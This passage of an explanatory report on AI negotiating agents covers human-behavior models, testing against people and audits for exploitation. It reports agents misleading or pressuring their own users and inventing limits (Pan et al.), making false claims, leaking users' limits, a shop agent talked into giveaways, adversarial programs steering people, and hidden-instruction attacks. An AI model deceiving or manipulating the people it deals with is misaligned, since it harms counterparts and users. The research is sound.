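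The same formula can predict people. In chess, Jacob and colleagues found that adding planning to an imitation model raised its accuracy in predicting the moves of players rated about 1900 from 53.2% to 54.3%. In both chess and Go, with some settings, the model with planning predicted moves better than the plain imitation model and also beat it in more than 90% of games. The gain in accuracy is small, but making an agent stronger usually makes it somewhat less realistic.

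Bakhtin and colleagues then built an agent called Diplodocus to play Diplomacy without messages. It assumed that other players followed human habits to varying degrees, but it gave those habits little weight when choosing its own moves, so it could make moves that people usually wouldn't. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, each game had one bot and six anonymous humans. Two versions of Diplodocus had the best average scores of all participants who played more than two games.

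The approach also worked in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), an agent that stayed close to human play did better with people than one trained as a best response to a model that imitates human play. The method requires a lot of human data.

Meta's Cicero, also from 2022, added conversation. It used a version of piKL to predict the other players' moves and choose its own, and a language model to write messages that fit its plan. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who took part in more than one game. Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues had people play about two dozen more games with it in 2024. Cicero again outplayed people, but mainly because of its strategy, and it was poor at persuasion. Its success is therefore good evidence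 for planning with a model of how people behave, but weaker evidence that an agent can talk people into better deals.

Gandhi, Sadigh and Goodman (2023), in *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models*, objected that a separate planner like Cicero's has to be retrained whenever the rules change. They instead gave a language model worked examples of listing the possible moves, calculating their values and inferring hidden information. The model found the best response in all 35 small games with simultaneous moves, compared with 10 of them without the examples. But the instructions specified a level-1 opponent, who picks the best response to random play, so the test does not show that such a model can predict people.

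### Trading one issue for another

When a negotiation is only about price, a better prediction mostly helps the agent claim a larger share of the surplus. With several issues, a better prediction can also increase the surplus, because the two sides may care about different issues.

Take the bicycle sale again, with limits of $200 and $140. The buyer would also like the bicycle delivered, which is worth $25 to her and would cost the seller $10 in time and fuel. The seller would like to keep riding it until the end of the month, which is worth $20 to him and would cost her $5 in bus fares. At a price of $170, the four possible packages give:

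| Package | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She collects it now | $30 | $30 | $60 |
| He delivers it now | $55 | $20 | $75 |
| She collects it at the end of the month | $25 | $50 | $75 |
| He delivers it at the end of the month | $50 | $40 | $90 |

If each side concedes on the issue it cares about less, both do better than with immediate collection. The agent can also adjust the price. With a precision of 0.1 per dollar, the seller accepts $160 for immediate collection with probability 88%, and the buyer's expected gain is about $35. Delivery at the end of the month for $150 gives the seller the same $20 gain, so he is equally likely to accept, but the buyer's expected gain is about $62.

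The agent has to ask for something in return for what it gives. If it agrees to wait until the end of the month without asking for delivery, the surplus still grows by $15, but the buyer ends up $5 worse off than with immediate collection at the same price. Cosentino and colleagues saw LLM agents make this kind of mistake when the agents knew the other side's priorities.

If the agent does not know what the seller values, it can offer two packages that are equally good for its user. Immediate collection at $170 and delivery at the end of the month at $190 both give her $30. The seller gains $30 from the first and $60 from the second, so he will probably choose the second. The agent can learn from his choice which package has more surplus to share. It could then propose end-of-month delivery at $175, which would give each side $45, although he may resist giving up the $190 he has already been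 offered.

Ten issues with four options each produce over a million possible packages. A program can still score all of them if each issue adds a fixed amount to the value of a deal. The agent should remove any package that is worse for both sides than another, then apply the expected-value rule to the rest.

### When the two sides meet again

A company that negotiates with the same supplier every month should consider more than its gain from the current deal. Suppose *m* is 30 and the company's agent can offer either 42 or 48 points each month. Offering 42 earns an average of 53 points a month, and offering 48 earns 51. Assume the supplier has a 5% chance of quitting after each month with the lower offer and a 2% chance after each month with the higher one. Over a year, the higher offer earns about 545 points and the lower one about 489. These quitting rates are invented, but they show how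 a small effect on the relationship can outweigh a larger share of each deal. A designer whose records cover only single negotiations can't estimate this effect.

Repeated dealings also give the counterpart time to learn when a bluff works. If the agent always raises its offer from 42 to 51 after a refusal, a supplier who notices will refuse 42 every time, whatever the fitted curve predicts. The agent therefore has to choose its whole sequence of offers at once, based on how a supplier who knew the sequence would respond.

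A counterpart may also mislead the agent on purpose. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) describes a player who acts very cautiously at first and becomes aggressive once the other player starts to exploit that caution. In one of Damer and Gini's experiments, an opponent watched for 50 rounds and then played a best response to what it had seen. By then, several agents that adjusted their caution to experience had become so confident in their predictions that they reacted slowly. A designer can reduce this problem by giving recent rounds more weight and limiting how much confidence the agent gains from past success.

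Being predictable can also help the agent. In Damer and Gini's version of the *traveler's dilemma*, two players each choose a number from 1 to 10, and both receive the lower number in points. If the numbers differ, the player who chose the lower one gets 1 point more and the other gets 1 point less. In equilibrium, both choose 1 and earn 1. But a player who is known to choose 10 gives the other a reason to choose 9 or 10, and so earns at least 8.

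A buyer with thousands of suppliers could similarly become known for making reasonable first offers and not improving them after a refusal. Suppliers would gain nothing by holding out, and talks would be short. The policy works only if the agent keeps to it, even when improving a refused offer would be profitable. It also gives up deals with suppliers whose minimum really is above the offer, so the agent should make exceptions for evidence that is hard to fake, such as an invoice showing the supplier's costs have risen.

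## Testing the agent against real people

An agent can fit past data well, beat other programs and still do badly against people. The only way to find out is to have it bargain with people who have something to gain or lose. Few researchers have published such tests. In one of the largest, an LLM negotiated against business students. It did better than they did on price and about as well on a job offer, but the test had no comparison group in which a person negotiated in the LLM's place. Most other evidence comes from studies in which people and LLMs did the same task separately, or LLMs bargained with each other. These studies are a weaker guide to how an agent will do against a person.

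### What a sound test needs

Suppose a designer reports that the bicycle agent contacted 100 sellers, made 80 deals, and paid an average of $38 less than its users' limits. These figures don't show whether the agent negotiates well, because human buyers might have done better with the same sellers. The designer needs a comparison group in which people buy for similar users, through the same chat and under the same time limit. The designer should also assign sellers to the two groups at random, because if sellers who dislike bots can ask for a human, the groups will differ before anyone makes an offer.

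A third group of sellers should face a program that simply splits the difference, to check that the behavioral model was worth building.

Now suppose the comparison with human buyers comes out like this:

| | Agent | Human buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers contacted | 100 | 100 |
| Deals | 80 | 92 |
| Average gain per deal | $38 | $34 |
| Average gain per seller contacted | $30.40 | $31.28 |

The agent gets better prices but earns its users slightly less, because it loses more deals. Comparing only completed deals also undoes the random assignment. The 80 sellers who closed a deal with the agent may have been more desperate to sell than the 92 who closed one with a person, so part of the $4 difference may come from the sellers rather than the agent.

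The test also needs real stakes, because someone who bargains over imaginary money loses nothing by refusing out of irritation or accepting just to finish. In their chip-trading game, Qian and colleagues paid people what they gained. They had also assigned the chips' values, so they could calculate the largest joint surplus the players could have reached. Real sales also have real stakes, but nobody can calculate the joint surplus because sellers keep their minimum prices private. A designer therefore needs both a paid laboratory test and a trial on real deals.

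Price and deal rate don't measure how the counterpart feels afterward. *Brave new procurement deals* reports three experiments on AI chatbots in talks between buyers and suppliers, two with business students and one with professional negotiators. A competitive chatbot won better terms, while a collaborative one left people more trusting, more satisfied and more willing to deal again. A company that measured only price would choose the competitive chatbot and might later lose the supplier. Since people don't always do what they say they will, the designer should also offer participants a second negotiation and see who accepts.

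A study needs fewer participants if each person bargains under several conditions, in random order. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) did this in *Choose Your Agent*, where 243 people played three bargaining games in groups of three, with access to a different kind of LLM assistance in each game. But someone who has just faced a bot may treat the next opponent differently, so the designer should check whether the results hold when only each person's first negotiation is counted.

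The GPT-5.4 experiment in Osaka met several of these requirements, since it paid participants and included a human-human group, but each negotiation had at most three offers.

### LLMs against people

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, a model from 2025, against students at the end of a negotiation course at an American business school. Of the 167 sessions, 144 were between a student and GPT-5.

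In the first case, a property sale, the student was always the seller, GPT-5 was the buyer, and they negotiated only the price. Of 89 sessions, 82 ended in a deal. The main analysis used 68 of these deals, balanced by who spoke first and which version of the agent took part. GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus and the students 39.7%. If sessions without a deal count as zero, the shares fall to about 56% and 37%.

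The paper's title calls this MBA-level performance, but only 27 of the 89 students said they were in an MBA program, and 45 were in other business programs. Only four described themselves as frequent or professional negotiators, so GPT-5 beat people with recent training but little experience.

A bigger weakness is that no human played the buyer. If human buyers also take about 60% from students in this case, GPT-5 has no advantage over them. Another 23 pairs of students negotiated with each other over a job offer, but GPT-5 played that case only against itself. The GPT-5 pairs scored 0.96 on a normalized scale of joint surplus, compared with 0.87 for the students. This suggests that GPT-5 is good at finding trades when the other side is also good at finding them.

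The second case with GPT-5 is more informative. Students negotiated a job offer with GPT-5 over seven issues, including salary, start date and location, just after learning how to handle such negotiations. In the 40 deals that the researchers analyzed, the students got 53.8% of the surplus, a lead that could easily be chance. A built-in advantage for one role cannot explain the result, because students played each side equally often. GPT-5 was probably about as good as the students, but 40 deals are too few to rule out a moderate advantage for either side.

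*PieArena* also compared agents with and without an explicit model of the counterpart. In the property sale, some students faced plain GPT-5, and others faced a version that kept a running list of what the student had offered, seemed to want and could not accept, and planned each round from it. The plain version took 58.1% of the surplus and the version with the list took 62.4%. Each version made only 34 deals. Judging by how much the students' shares varied, a test would need nearly 300 deals per version to detect a difference of this size reliably. The case was also a poor test of the list, because a seller who negotiates only about price has no other priorities to track.

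Chen and Huang's supply-chain study, *Haggling with a Bot* (2026), is closer to how companies use such agents. Fu and colleagues report that its results mostly matched those of negotiations between humans, except that LLM suppliers won higher prices when human retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers. Liang and Xu add that the LLM suppliers behaved stably only with outside guidance on the minimum profit to accept. The human-like results therefore came from an LLM with an explicit profit minimum and may not hold for one without it.

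Perhaps the LLM concedes when retailers can write messages explaining their risk or complaining about the price. Without messages, retailers can only refuse. But removing conversation does not always favor the same side. When Liang and Xu limited LLMs to exchanging numbers, the buyer's share of the surplus rose from 41.9% to 51.3% in negotiations between two copies of GPT-5-mini, but surplus shifted toward sellers with the stronger Gemini models. A designer should test the agent in the channel its users will use, whether free chat or a form.

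Trials on real marketplaces are only beginning. In February, Deng registered a randomized experiment on AI-assisted bargaining with real buyers on Xianyu (*AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 2026), but no results seem to be out yet. No one seems to have published a trial of the strongest models of late 2026 against people with money at stake.

### People and models on the same task

Other researchers have given people and LLMs the same negotiation without having them negotiate with each other. This shows how their behavior differs, but it doesn't show how well an agent would do against a person, because that depends on how the person responds.

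In Qian and colleagues' game, each group of three was made up entirely of people, LLMs or Bayesian agents. At medium difficulty, LLMs captured up to 62% of the possible gains, and people captured 59%. The LLMs proposed cautious trades that were generous to the other players, who usually accepted. People proposed trades that looked fair, which were refused more often. The Bayesian agents did best. They made self-interested proposals, which the other players often rejected.

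When all three players are generous, an LLM's generosity does little to worsen its group's results, because each player also receives good offers. Against two people who bargain harder, the same LLM might end up well below 62%. The Bayesian agents' hard proposals could also fail against people who take offense. The experiment cannot show whether either would happen. Its LLMs, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are also from 2024.

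In the house sale that Shah and colleagues studied, most models settled near the lower edge of the bargaining zone, while people settled near the middle. Some of the models playing the seller revealed their minimum price early, against their instructions. Shah and colleagues then gave one or both sides more or less bargaining power by changing their alternatives and time pressure. These changes should have moved the price, but it mostly did not move in the expected direction.

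Background information mattered more. Adding a description of the house and nearby sales to the prompt raised GPT-4.1-mini's median price from $225,000 in all six power scenarios to between $230,000 and $233,800. The description changed neither side's limit, yet it moved the price by at least $5,000 in a bargaining zone only $10,000 wide.

Shah and colleagues concluded that better models do not negotiate better. Their evidence is thin, because they tested only four small OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. GPT-5's results against students suggest that larger models can do considerably better. The experiment is still a good reason to check whether an agent responds to bargaining power, for example by telling it that a second bicycle is for sale nearby and seeing whether its offers fall.

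### Thousands of agents against each other

The largest experiment on AI negotiators tested agents against each other rather than against people. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) invited people to write instructions for an agent, then had every agent negotiate with every other over a lease, a job offer and the sale of a chair. According to Liang and Xu, the version published in *PNAS* in 2026 covers 182,812 negotiations between agents written by 286 people. The more detailed results below come from the earlier version, which covers about 120,000.

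An LLM rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for *warmth* (friendliness and empathy) and *dominance* (assertiveness and self-interest). Warm agents reached deals more often and left the other agents more satisfied. In the lease and job cases, they also earned more points overall because they reached more deals. But Vaccaro and colleagues found that warm agents earned less than cold ones in negotiations that ended in a deal. Dominant agents earned more per deal, but the two sides together gained less.

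MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two of the entries. An agent named "The Art of the Deal" was told to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Other agents often walked away from it, so it struggled to gain much. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport and then use everything it learned to get the most out of the deal. It did well at reaching deals, claiming value and satisfying its counterparts.

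These results do not prove that warmth caused the success, because people who wrote warm instructions may also have written instructions that were better in other ways. Vaccaro and Curhan have since proposed experiments that would vary warmth and dominance directly. Also, every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the competition measured how that model reacts to warmth.

Some evidence suggests that people react to the agents much as AI counterparts do. In a side study, 259 people took part in 1,550 negotiations with the agents, and their satisfaction ratings had a correlation of 0.54 with those of AI counterparts. Vaccaro and colleagues took this as a sign that the findings carry over to people. But the AI ratings account for only about 29% of the variation in the human ones, and similar satisfaction ratings don't show that prices or deal rates would be similar too. Vaccaro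 and colleagues also estimated that ranking the agents reliably would take at least 100 negotiations with people per agent, whereas 1,550 negotiations spread over about 250 agents average about six each.

Vaccaro and Curhan cite an experiment by Martha Jeong and colleagues in which people who communicated warmly got worse economic outcomes when bargaining over a fixed amount. This is consistent with the warm agents' lower earnings per deal. GPT-4o-mini walked away from cold bargainers often enough that warm agents earned more overall, but it remains unclear whether people would do the same.

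Vaccaro warned in MIT Sloan's statement that what works against AI agents differs from what works against people. For example, one of the agents best at claiming value tricked other agents into revealing private information with a message that would hardly fool a person.

### Why simulated counterparts mislead

Designers like simulated counterparts because they can test an agent against a thousand of them in an afternoon at little cost. But simulated counterparts can make the wrong strategy look best, and running more simulations does not correct this.

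LLMs agree too readily. Nearly all of Liang and Xu's negotiations between LLMs ended in a deal, compared with about 92% of the sessions between students and GPT-5. The tasks were different, but LLMs also accepted trades easily in Qian and colleagues' game. Suppose simulated bicycle sellers accept $155 in 95% of cases and $165 in 99%. A buyer willing to pay up to $200 gains an average of $43 by offering $155 and $35 by offering $165, so the designer chooses $155. If real sellers accept $155 only 60% of the time and $165 85% of the time, the average gains are $27 and $30, and the designer should have chosen $165.

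Results also depend on which provider's model simulates the counterpart. When two copies of the same model bargained, the buyer's average share of the surplus was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen. In negotiations between different providers' strongest models, Qwen kept only 27% of the surplus as a seller, while Gemini kept 48%. On a $60 surplus, a buyer's agent would gain $44 against Qwen and $31 against Gemini, so a designer who tested only against Qwen would overrate the agent.

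Annoyed people often stop replying, but a simulated seller that has to answer every message cannot. LLM sellers also resemble each other more than people do, so the test will contain too few of the stubborn or confused sellers who cause the most trouble.

Simulations are still a good way to find faults that don't depend on human psychology. When *PieArena* gave LLMs a negotiation in which no acceptable deal existed, only 149 of 232 models walked away in all six attempts. In negotiations between LLMs, GPT-4.1 calculated the value of its own deal correctly only 5.4% of the time, while GPT-5.2 always got it right. Adding a list of the counterpart's wishes made some models less accurate, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 falling from 80% to 57%.

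Simulations can reveal dishonesty too. An AI judge found about one false claim for every three messages that GPT-5.2 sent. A model with a lie rate 30 percentage points above its opponent's gained only about 1 percentage point more of the surplus, so a user whose agent tells the truth would lose very little, at least against other LLMs.

### A test before release

A small team could test its agent in five steps:

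1. Run several hundred simulated negotiations with LLMs from at least two providers. Include cases with no possible deal and counterparts that stop replying. Use the results to fix faults, not to choose between offers.
2. Write down the main outcome, the number of participants and the results that would stop the release before seeing any data. The main outcome should be the user's average gain per counterpart contacted.
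3. Pay people to bargain with limits that the team assigns, and randomly match them with the agent, a human negotiator or a program that splits the difference. With 230 people in each group, the test would probably detect a fall in the deal rate from 90% to 80%, or a change of five percentage points in the user's share of the surplus. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% takes about 680 per group.
4. Ask the counterparts how satisfied they are, and offer them another negotiation with the same opponent.
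5. Try the agent on real, inexpensive deals, with a person approving each one. Keep sending a random share of counterparts to human negotiators after the release, since people will learn how the agent behaves.

If the agent even once agrees to a deal beyond the user's limit, reveals that limit, or makes a false claim about the goods or other offers, the team should fix it and restart the test before releasing it. Even if no such failure occurs in 300 negotiations, the true failure rate could be as high as 1%.

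The team should also delay the release if users clearly gain less per counterpart than with the simple program, or if fewer people accept a second negotiation with the agent than with a human. It should do the same if the test was too small to rule out a drop in the deal rate that would be unacceptable to users, or if the agent's acceptance curve does not match what people did. In that last case, good average results may be due to luck or to easy counterparts.

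## Checking who can be exploited

An agent can pass a release test and still take most of its gains from confused or inexperienced people, because average results do not show who lost. The user can also lose if a counterpart talks the agent into a bad deal. In laboratory games, programs with a learned model of human choice have steered people toward the programs' goals. When agents trade with each other, people whose agents use weaker models get worse prices and do not seem to notice. There is much less evidence that agents profit from human biases in real negotiations.

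### Steering people with a learned model

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built programs that steer people's choices. They first trained a neural network to predict people's next moves from records of ordinary play. They then trained a second program, the *adversary*, against this network, rewarding it whenever the network did what they wanted people to do. Training the adversary on people directly would have taken far too many games, so people played only against the finished version.

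In the first game, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and a smiling or sad face showed whether each choice had won. Before every choice, the adversary decided which squares would win. It tried to make people prefer one square, the target, but had to give each square exactly 25 wins over the whole game. The 157 participants chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from equal rewards. In simulations, the adversary placed the target's wins in rounds when people were likely to choose it. It placed the other square's wins in rounds when people were unlikely to choose that square, so they saw few of those wins.

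In the second game, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only the order of the shapes and had no information about the individual, including how they were responding. People made slightly more errors against the adversary than when the order was random (11.7 compared with 9.5 in 350 rounds).

The third game is the closest to bargaining. In each of ten rounds, an investor receives 20 units and can send any part of them to a trustee. The researchers triple the amount sent, and the trustee decides how much to return. People played the investor, and the program played the trustee. Dezfouli and colleagues trained a profit-seeking version to earn as much as possible and an equalizing version to make both players' total earnings the same. The profit-seeking version earned significantly more from 209 people than random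 repayments did, and the equalizing version left a significantly smaller gap between the players' earnings.

The profit-seeking version was generous at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Suppose an investor sends only 4 units, which become 12. Early in the game, the program might return 9, so she gains 5 and has good reason to send more. If she later sends 16 and gets nothing back, she loses all 16.

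### What carries over to bargaining

Most designers would give a bargaining agent the same goal as the profit-seeking version. If they train it against simulated suppliers to maximize the user's total gain, they are using much the same method, and the agent may learn the same tactic without anyone intending it. For example, it might pay a new supplier well for three months, then cut its offers once she has turned other customers away. The equalizing version used the same model of people with a different goal, so the program's effect on people depended on its goal as well as its model.

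A more accurate model of people can improve an agent's forecasts of their choices and also its ability to steer them. In the game with the squares, Dezfouli and colleagues also tried an adversary that had practiced on a standard learning algorithm instead of their model of people. It got that model to choose the target 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the adversary that had practiced on the model itself.

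Other features of these experiments are absent from a bicycle sale. The adversary controlled everything that people learned about the squares, and it had many rounds to shape their expectations. A bicycle seller exchanges a few messages with the agent, can look up what similar bicycles cost, and can stop replying. The most exposed people are probably those who deal with the same agent every month and get most of their price information from it, such as a small supplier with one large customer.

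*Attractor Inversion*, a later paper by George, Iyer and colleagues, replaced the opaque network with a much smaller one to find out how such reward schedules steer people. It also developed a method for auditing systems that might be steering people this way. The method probably suits an app that hands out rewards on a schedule better than a chat about price. Other researchers modeled how people use an AI's explanations, then altered the explanations to push people toward particular decisions. This worked, and people often noticed nothing wrong. Haggling is more like this than like scheduled rewards, because a negotiating agent also gives reasons for its offers, but a seller has more cause to distrust a buyer's reasons than an adviser's.

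### When one side has the better agent

A person can also lose to someone who doesn't exploit biases but has a better agent. *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with 69 Anthropic employees. In December 2025, Claude, Anthropic's LLM, interviewed each one about what they wanted to buy and sell. An agent with a $100 budget then traded for each person on the company's chat platform without consulting them again. In the market whose deals people actually carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

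Anthropic ran three more markets with the same people and goods. In two of the four markets, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest at the time.

| Outcome | Difference with Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|
| Price received as a seller | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid as a buyer | $2.45 lower |
| Deals per person | About 2 more |
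| Chance that an item sells | 7 percentage points higher, which could be chance |
| Fairness rating, from 1 to 7 | Almost none (4.05 and 4.06) |

These price differences are large for goods with a median price of $12. One Haiku agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, while an Opus agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $65. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. That $5.55 gap probably overstates the Haiku buyers' disadvantage because the two averages cover different items. The $2.45 estimate compares sales of the same item, but even it may be too high, since Opus agents may have been better at finding good opportunities.

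Each end of the fairness scale meant unfair to a different side, so opposite complaints could cancel out in the averages. Anthropic also asked people to rank the results of all four markets. Of the 28 people who were represented by Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. That split could be chance, but with so few people, it is also consistent with three quarters of users preferring the stronger model's results. The rankings are therefore weak evidence that people cannot tell the difference.

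Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, which explained almost all of the difference. The agents could follow instructions about style. When one employee asked their agent to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, it wrote its listings and offers in that voice.

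Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) was a more controlled sequel to Project Deal. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books. Each person also ranked ten books, and the agent's ranking agreed with its user's on 61% of the 45 pairs, or about 27, compared with 22 or 23 for guessing. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about their users. In Project Deal, one agent had bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

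Anthropic then reran every market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model again affected results more than the instructions did. A sale in Project Deal suggests a possible reason. An Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and several buyers bid it up to $65. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and let a buyer talk it down to $35. The Opus agent chose a better starting price and benefited from competition, and telling an agent to be tough does not teach it to do either. Instructions did affect results in the MIT competition, where every agent ran on the same model.

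Agents did all the bargaining in Project Deal and Project Swap, so the results show the effects of unequal skill between agents. They contain no evidence of agents profiting from human anger, anchoring or confusion.

### People who talk the agent into bad deals

In 2025, Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office and take requests from employees by chat. Employees talked it into numerous discounts and some free goods, including a tungsten cube. It sold other metal cubes for less than it had paid. After an employee pointed out that almost all its customers qualified for its 25% employee discount, it announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It also didn't take up a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online.

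Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and another AI agent as chief executive. The shop's finances improved, but the executive probably deserves little of the credit. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop an item's full price. The executive approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same weaknesses, so designers should not rely on one copy of an LLM to restrain another. A fixed procedure worked better, as the shopkeeper's prices rose and became more realistic when Anthropic instructed it to check costs and delivery times before quoting.

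Employees still found ways to fool it. One claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the chief executive, and the shopkeeper accepted the claim. Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal reporters test the shop. They talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its inventory, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

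These customers were often trying to break the shop for fun, and no human shopkeeper was tested under the same pressure. Several newer models have also come out since. Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, which made them act like a friend who just wants to be nice. If so, a more capable model could have the same weakness. An agent can also be too generous without any pressure, as GPT-5.4 was in the Osaka experiment.

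A counterpart may try to use a misleading question or an instruction hidden in a message to make the agent reveal its user's limit. Anthropic warns of both risks. Some agents reveal the limit without being tricked. In Project Deal, one buyer's agent announced that it had up to $100 to spend on a bicycle, which was its user's whole starting budget.

The safest design keeps the limit out of the LLM's instructions. If ordinary code stores the limit and chooses the offers, the LLM cannot reveal it. A patient counterpart can still learn something about it from the agent's offers, especially over repeated deals.

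Asking the user to approve each deal may help less than it seems to. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with an AI agent that researchers had randomly assigned to favor one option. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time. Their agent was an assistant with nothing to sell, but a bicycle buyer may be just as ready to follow her own agent's advice to accept $185. So the approval screen should show her what similar bicycles have sold for along with the agent's recommendation.

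### Who bears the losses

Project Deal measured what people lose by having a weaker agent. Poorer people will plausibly lose more often if stronger models cost more, but this is conjecture. Anthropic also cites a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's demographics and prompting strategies affected how well their agents did. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Virtual Agent Economies* that an economy of AI agents could worsen inequality, though this is a forecast.

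Bargaining theory also predicts that people who are short of money or time get worse deals, even if they make no mistakes. In Rubinstein's model, if both sides have a discount factor of 0.9 and the buyer proposes first, the seller gets 47% of the surplus. If the seller needs rent money this week and his discount factor falls to 0.5, he gets 9%. He reasons perfectly in both cases, so an audit that checked only for biases would miss his loss. Real people rarely accept such unequal splits, but an agent that detects urgency and presses harder would make splits more unequal.

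The argument about inexperience is less direct. *Position* (2025), a paper on people who make decisions with AI help, calculated how vulnerable they would be to manipulation under different assumptions. Vulnerability was greatest when the person and the AI were each right only 20% of the time. A person who was right 80% of the time could compensate for a poor AI. The paper assumed these accuracy rates and did not measure actual losses, and its setting was not bargaining. The analysts' 86% is a reason not to assume that expertise always protects people. However, such decisions often have more than one reasonable answer, so following the agent was not necessarily a mistake.

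### Signs in the logs

A team can start by comparing the agent's results with inexperienced and experienced counterparts. Suppose it pays first-time sellers $12 less than similar bicycles usually sell for, and experienced sellers $4 less. Some of the $8 gap may be innocent, since first-time sellers may have worse bicycles or describe them badly. A program that splits the difference provides a comparison:

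| Buyer | Discount from first-time sellers | Discount from experienced sellers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | $12 | $4 | $8 |
| Simple program | $7 | $4 | $3 |

If the team assigned sellers at random, the extra $5 probably comes from how the agent bargains. But if prices within each of the four groups have a standard deviation of $15, the team needs about 280 sales per group to detect that $5 reliably.

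A seller may show confusion by asking what a term means, contradicting something he wrote earlier, or offering a price that is obviously a typing error. An LLM can mark such messages without seeing the agent's replies, and the team can then compare the agent's replies to them with its replies to ordinary messages. A good agent explains or corrects the mistake. If the agent brings up deadlines or other sellers, or makes tougher offers, more often after confused messages, it may have learned that confused people give in.

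When the agent negotiates with the same person repeatedly, the team should check whether the terms start out generous and get worse as the person commits more, as happened in the trust game. A fall in market prices could also explain worse terms, so the team should check for that first.

Counterparts who regret a deal may later cancel it, complain, ask to reopen it, or refuse to negotiate again. Others may get a bad deal and not complain because they don't know a better one was possible. The team can contact a random sample of counterparts a week after the deal, show them recent prices for similar goods, and ask whether they would make the same deal again.

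The team can also use the logs to find losses to the user. If many final prices fall just inside the user's limit, the limit may be leaking, or counterparts may have learned that the agent gives way under pressure. The team should count everything the agent gives away, including refunds and extras, because in Project Vend, discounts fell while refunds rose. The team should also read the conversations in which the agent made a large concession after an unsupported claim, such as a rival offer with no link, and check whether the same counterparts keep getting better terms.

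## Deciding whether the agent may use a counterpart's biases

A team that finds its agent earning more from tired or confused people still has to decide whether that is wrong. The arguments on both sides matter most for tactics that fall between forecasting someone's behavior, which is harmless, and inventing facts to mislead them, which is harmful. On balance, the arguments support allowing an ambitious opening offer but not an offer timed for when someone's judgment is worst.

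### From a forecast to a lie

Suppose the agent is buying a used car for a woman who would pay up to $10,000. A private seller is asking $9,800. A dealer has offered him $8,000, so that is his minimum. Similar cars sell for about $9,200. The agent could use what it knows about people in five ways, roughly from mild to severe:

1. It predicts that he would refuse $8,300 as an insult, so it offers $8,800.
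2. It opens at $7,800 because a low first number will drag down his idea of what the car is worth.
3. It times its offer. If he has mentioned that he is exhausted after a night shift, it writes just before he goes to bed. If he is moving abroad on Sunday, it waits until Saturday.
4. It creates false urgency by telling him that the buyer will put a deposit on another car within the hour. There is no other car.
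5. It tells him that this model has a known gearbox fault, which it has made up.

### Loyalty to the user

The simplest argument for letting the agent use every advantage is that it works for the buyer. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, argue that an agent representing someone else should not have the usual aim of helping whoever is writing to it. In their example, a car seller's agent has instructions to keep her $12,000 minimum secret but names the figure as soon as the buyer asks. When the buyer threatens to leave, the agent agrees to $11,500 and adds that the seller seems motivated to sell.

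An agent can avoid all of these failures by keeping secrets and holding its position, without using anyone's biases. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a more demanding form of loyalty, in which the agent maximizes the principal's benefit above all else unless that means breaking the law. On that view, the agent should send the exhausted seller a late-night offer wherever this is legal.

But the buyer can't give her agent a permission that she doesn't have. If it would be wrong for her to invent a gearbox fault, it would also be wrong for her to have someone else do it. She may hire an agent that bargains better than she does, because that adds skill without expanding the tactics she may use. Defense lawyers are the best counterexample, since they may cast doubt on a witness they believe, which would be wrong in most other settings. But a court also has a prosecutor and a judge to protect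 the truth, and the car seller has neither. Loyalty is a good reason to choose whichever acceptable tactic serves the buyer best, but we need other arguments to decide which tactics are acceptable.

Agents that mislead the other side may not be doing what their users want. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, had eight LLMs play seven bargaining games against copies of themselves, with and without a simulated user taking part. One user described a target as flexible and told the agent not to invent a stricter limit, but the agent told the other side that the target was non-negotiable. Agents presented a preference as a fixed limit in 3% of negotiations without a user and 17% of those with one. They also misled or pressured the user in 14% of the negotiations that included one.

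### Bargaining as a game

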